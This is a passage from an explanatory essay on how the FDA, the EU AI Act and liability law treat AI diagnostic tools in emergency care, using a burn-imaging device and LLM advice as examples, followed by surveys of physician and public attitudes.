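The natural comparison would be with the care patients get now. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with burns, 100 of them deep, DeepView alone would raise 3.5 more false alarms than burn physicians for each extra deep burn it found. The FDA would have to decide whether that is acceptable when no clinician checks the alarms.

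Besides showing that the device is accurate, the maker would need evidence that staff without burn training can take usable images and that a follow-up visit catches most missed burns before they do lasting harm. The DeepView order covers only thermal burns, so an autonomous version would also have to identify and exclude chemical and electrical burns, a task the physician does now.

For LLMs, the FDA is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither guidance nor policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the discussion paper would rate risk on two scales. The first runs from software that only informs, to software that directs a clinician's action or acts under supervision, to software that acts alone. The second is the harm a wrong output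 could do. An LLM that overlooked the scalded woman's burned airway would therefore face stricter requirements if it could discharge her than if it only added to a physician's list.

The paper proposes testing such software somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test physicians. A program would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety. Its maker would then confirm the results clinically, for example by running it on current patients without letting anyone act on its output. This clinical step would address the main weakness of the Boston and Microsoft experiments, their use of old records.

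The FDA has not decided how much evidence each level of risk would require, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has endorsed this trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to issue draft guidance on generative AI within the coming year. No medical device on the American market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive.

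### Software that the FDA does not review

Hospitals can still use some LLM advice because American law does not treat all decision support as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments and monitors.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
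3. It gives a clinician recommendations but does not direct or replace the clinician's judgment.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely mainly on the software.

DeepView fails the first criterion because it analyses images. An LLM that assessed burn photographs would fail for the same reason, but one that read only the written record could meet all four criteria.

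The FDA issued *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance explains how the agency applies the criteria. It recommends that software meet the fourth criterion by identifying its inputs, describing in plain language how it was developed and tested, and telling the clinician when information is missing. It treats software for urgent decisions as failing that criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice. It also cites automation bias, which it says grows when people must act quickly.

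The guidance gives many examples, some of which differ mainly in urgency.

| No FDA review expected | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Estimating a patient's future risk of heart disease or stroke | Estimating the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommending care for chronic back pain | Recommending care for back pain after an injury |
| Listing fluid options from a daily blood panel | Raising an alert from hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings |
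| Listing possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and blood results | Raising an alert for sepsis or stroke |

Before January, the FDA applied the urgency test under the third criterion. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, confirm that the test now falls under the fourth. The change has little practical effect. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA has not changed its overall approach to urgent decisions and still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

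This matters a great deal in an emergency department, where one physician may see a sprained ankle and a lung clot within ten minutes. A list of possible diagnoses for the breathless woman with the scald clearly looks time-critical. The same software might be exempt when used for the ankle, so a company selling one product for both patients could not safely assume the exemption covered it.

The FDA does not check the accuracy of exempt software before hospitals use it, so the clinician's review is the main safeguard for each patient. But the fourth criterion requires only that the software make review possible, and the experiments described earlier found that clinicians often do not carry out that review or catch mistakes. The agency has good reason to regulate urgent advice, but much weaker grounds for assuming that clinicians with more time will review advice adequately.

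Fully automated software does not qualify for this exemption because no clinician reviews its recommendations. Software that advises patients directly is also a device under the guidance, although the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

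For some uses of biometric identification, such as face recognition, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it does not require a clinician to approve each diagnosis. A hospital might therefore comply by monitoring an autonomous system closely and keeping the power to stop it. Whether that would be enough depends on the risk, because the law requires stronger oversight for more dangerous and more autonomous systems.

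Emergency software can be high-risk for two reasons, and each has its own date.

| Software | Where the AI Act covers it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for triaging emergency patients | Annex III, a list of high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an outside assessment | Annex I, a list of product safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

A tool that suggests a triage level belongs in the first row. A burn camera like DeepView belongs in the second, because EU device law requires an independent body to assess most diagnostic software. Triage software that also needs this assessment seems to fit both rows, so its maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

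The EU set both dates in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They replaced the earlier deadlines of August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and August 2027 for medical devices. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the delayed duties.

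Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension, because lawmakers set fixed dates that do not depend on when technical standards are finished. But the new duties apply to a system marketed before its compliance date only if its maker later changes the design significantly, and systems used by public authorities fall under a separate rule. Some hospitals could therefore be using older triage software that is not subject to Article 14 well after 2027.

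Duties for medical devices may also become lighter. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* says the amendment limits certain requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out the details, so it is too early to know exactly what human oversight of a burn camera will involve.

### One missed deep burn

None of these rules determines who pays when a diagnosis is wrong. Suppose a man with a palm-sized scald on his forearm goes to a hospital without a burn surgeon. The burn is deep, but DeepView's map shows no coloured area. The hospital sends him home without a follow-up appointment. Three weeks later the wound is still open. He needs a graft and is left with a tight scar.

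The law varies by country and by American state, but a patient who sues a clinician usually has to prove that the care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the harm. Causation is hard to prove here because the man needed a graft anyway, so he can claim only for what the delay made worse.

Under partnership, the first depends on what the physician did:

- If the physician never touched the wound and relied on the blank map, the man has a strong case, because the label requires a clinical assessment too. The physician could reply that the FDA's order describes a blank map as indicating that no deep burn is present.
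- If the physician pressed the wound, found it pale and painless, and still followed the map, the case is stronger still.
- If the examination also suggested a shallow burn, the physician may have acted reasonably, and the man may get nothing from the physician.

If DeepView had instead correctly flagged the burn and the physician had overruled it, the coloured map would be on record as strong evidence against the physician. Following a false alarm, however, may look prudent, so physicians who worry about lawsuits have a reason to follow alarms they doubt. This could send more patients for needless transfers or surgery.

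The man could also sue the maker. He would usually have to show that the product was defective or its warnings inadequate. If the maker has published the device's miss rate, a miss does not prove a defect. In many American states, the maker of a prescription device can meet its duty to warn by warning the physician. Keeping a physician involved therefore gives the maker some legal protection, as well as giving the patient a second assessment.

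Under full automation, a nurse takes the image and the software sends the man home. No physician has examined him, so responsibility falls mainly on the maker and the hospital. DeepView's current label rules out this use, so he would have a strong case against the hospital if it used the device this way. If the FDA had authorised the device to work alone, he would have to show that the device was defective or that the hospital had used it badly, for example by accepting a blurred image or arranging no follow-up.

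The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. American courts have been less consistent. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses and carry insurance.

This policy would help patients, but it could discourage safer care. If each missed deep burn among the same 1,000 people caused $50,000 of harm, a maker liable for every miss would pay $650,000 for DeepView's 13 misses. Burn physicians would miss 59, but if only one miss in ten led to a payment because the rest were not negligent, they would pay about $295,000. The software would harm far fewer people but cost more than twice as much in damages, so a hospital or maker that looked only at legal costs would prefer the less accurate physicians. Lawmakers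 could avoid this by paying patients for serious misses from a common fund, whether a person or a program made the mistake.

### Blame without control

Critics of partnership object that clinicians can take the blame for errors nobody could expect them to catch. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

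The objection is strong when the reviewer sees only what the machine saw. If a physician at a screen approves 60 blank burn maps in a shift, one or two of those patients would have a deep burn, at the rates in the example above. The physician cannot press the wounds and may have a minute for each image, so making the physician liable would do little to prevent misses. It would also obscure the decisions of the maker, which set the threshold for colouring skin, and the hospital, which decided how many maps one person should review.

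The objection is much weaker when the physician is at the bedside. Someone who can press the wound, ask about pain and book another appointment has real control and can fairly be expected to use it. The EU's requirement that overseers have competence, training and authority partly answers the objection, though a hospital could formally meet it and still give overseers too little time.

Defenders of partnership reply that patients need an answerable person. Besides damages, the man with the scald might want someone to explain what happened, arrange the graft quickly and make sure that the next patient gets a follow-up visit. A program can produce an explanation and an apology, but it cannot lose its licence or feel shame.

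This is a good argument for having an answerable person, but not for having that person review every diagnosis. In hospital laboratories, analysers already release many routine blood results that nobody checks individually, and a laboratory director answers for the whole system. A burn service could likewise name a physician who chooses the software, monitors its misses and can switch it off.

The comparison is limited because laboratory staff can test an analyser every day on samples with known values, while a burn's true depth may take three weeks to emerge. To check the software, the named physician would need follow-up visits for a good share of the patients it cleared. Without those visits, the physician would be responsible in name only, like the one approving blank maps.

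### What physicians and potential patients say

Surveys suggest that emergency physicians are hopeful about AI, but these surveys are weak evidence about the whole profession. For *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence*, Shy, Baloescu and colleagues (2025) invited all members of the American College of Emergency Physicians to take part between September 2024 and February 2025. Only 658 responded, 1.8% of the membership, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer.

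Of the physicians who answered the survey by Shy and colleagues, 75% agreed that AI would make emergency care more efficient and 57% that it would improve quality. Some were concerned about bias in AI systems (38%) or that AI would reduce the number of emergency physicians needed (12%). Only 29 of the 658 reported that their health system provided an AI tool for diagnosis, so most were describing expectations rather than experience with such a tool. Shy and colleagues do not report whether the physicians would accept AI diagnosis without a clinician.

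For *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) surveyed members of the German public online in late 2023 about software that would advise emergency physicians who guide ambulance crews by video. They analysed 497 responses. Among the 312 people who completed the acceptance questions, average agreement with positive statements about the software was 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 4. Having experienced emergency care made no significant difference to their agreement.

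In written answers, participants consistently wanted physicians to make the final decisions. But the questionnaire had already told them that the software would not replace the physician, who would remain responsible for every decision. Their answers therefore show support for the arrangement they had read about, and are only weak evidence of how they would choose between a physician and more accurate software working alone.

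One participant asked who would be liable if an AI made a treatment error, and another feared that physicians would follow the software to protect themselves legally.

The sample was not representative. Durdova and colleagues recruited people through websites, social media, flyers and a patient organisation, and reached few people without a high school diploma. They also removed 15 people with unusual acceptance scores, which is questionable in an opinion survey because it may have excluded the firmest opponents or supporters. People who used chatbots more often were more accepting of the software. Chatbot use has grown a great deal since 2023, so acceptance may be higher now, but we cannot tell from the survey whether using chatbots made people more accepting or whether people who already liked AI used them more.
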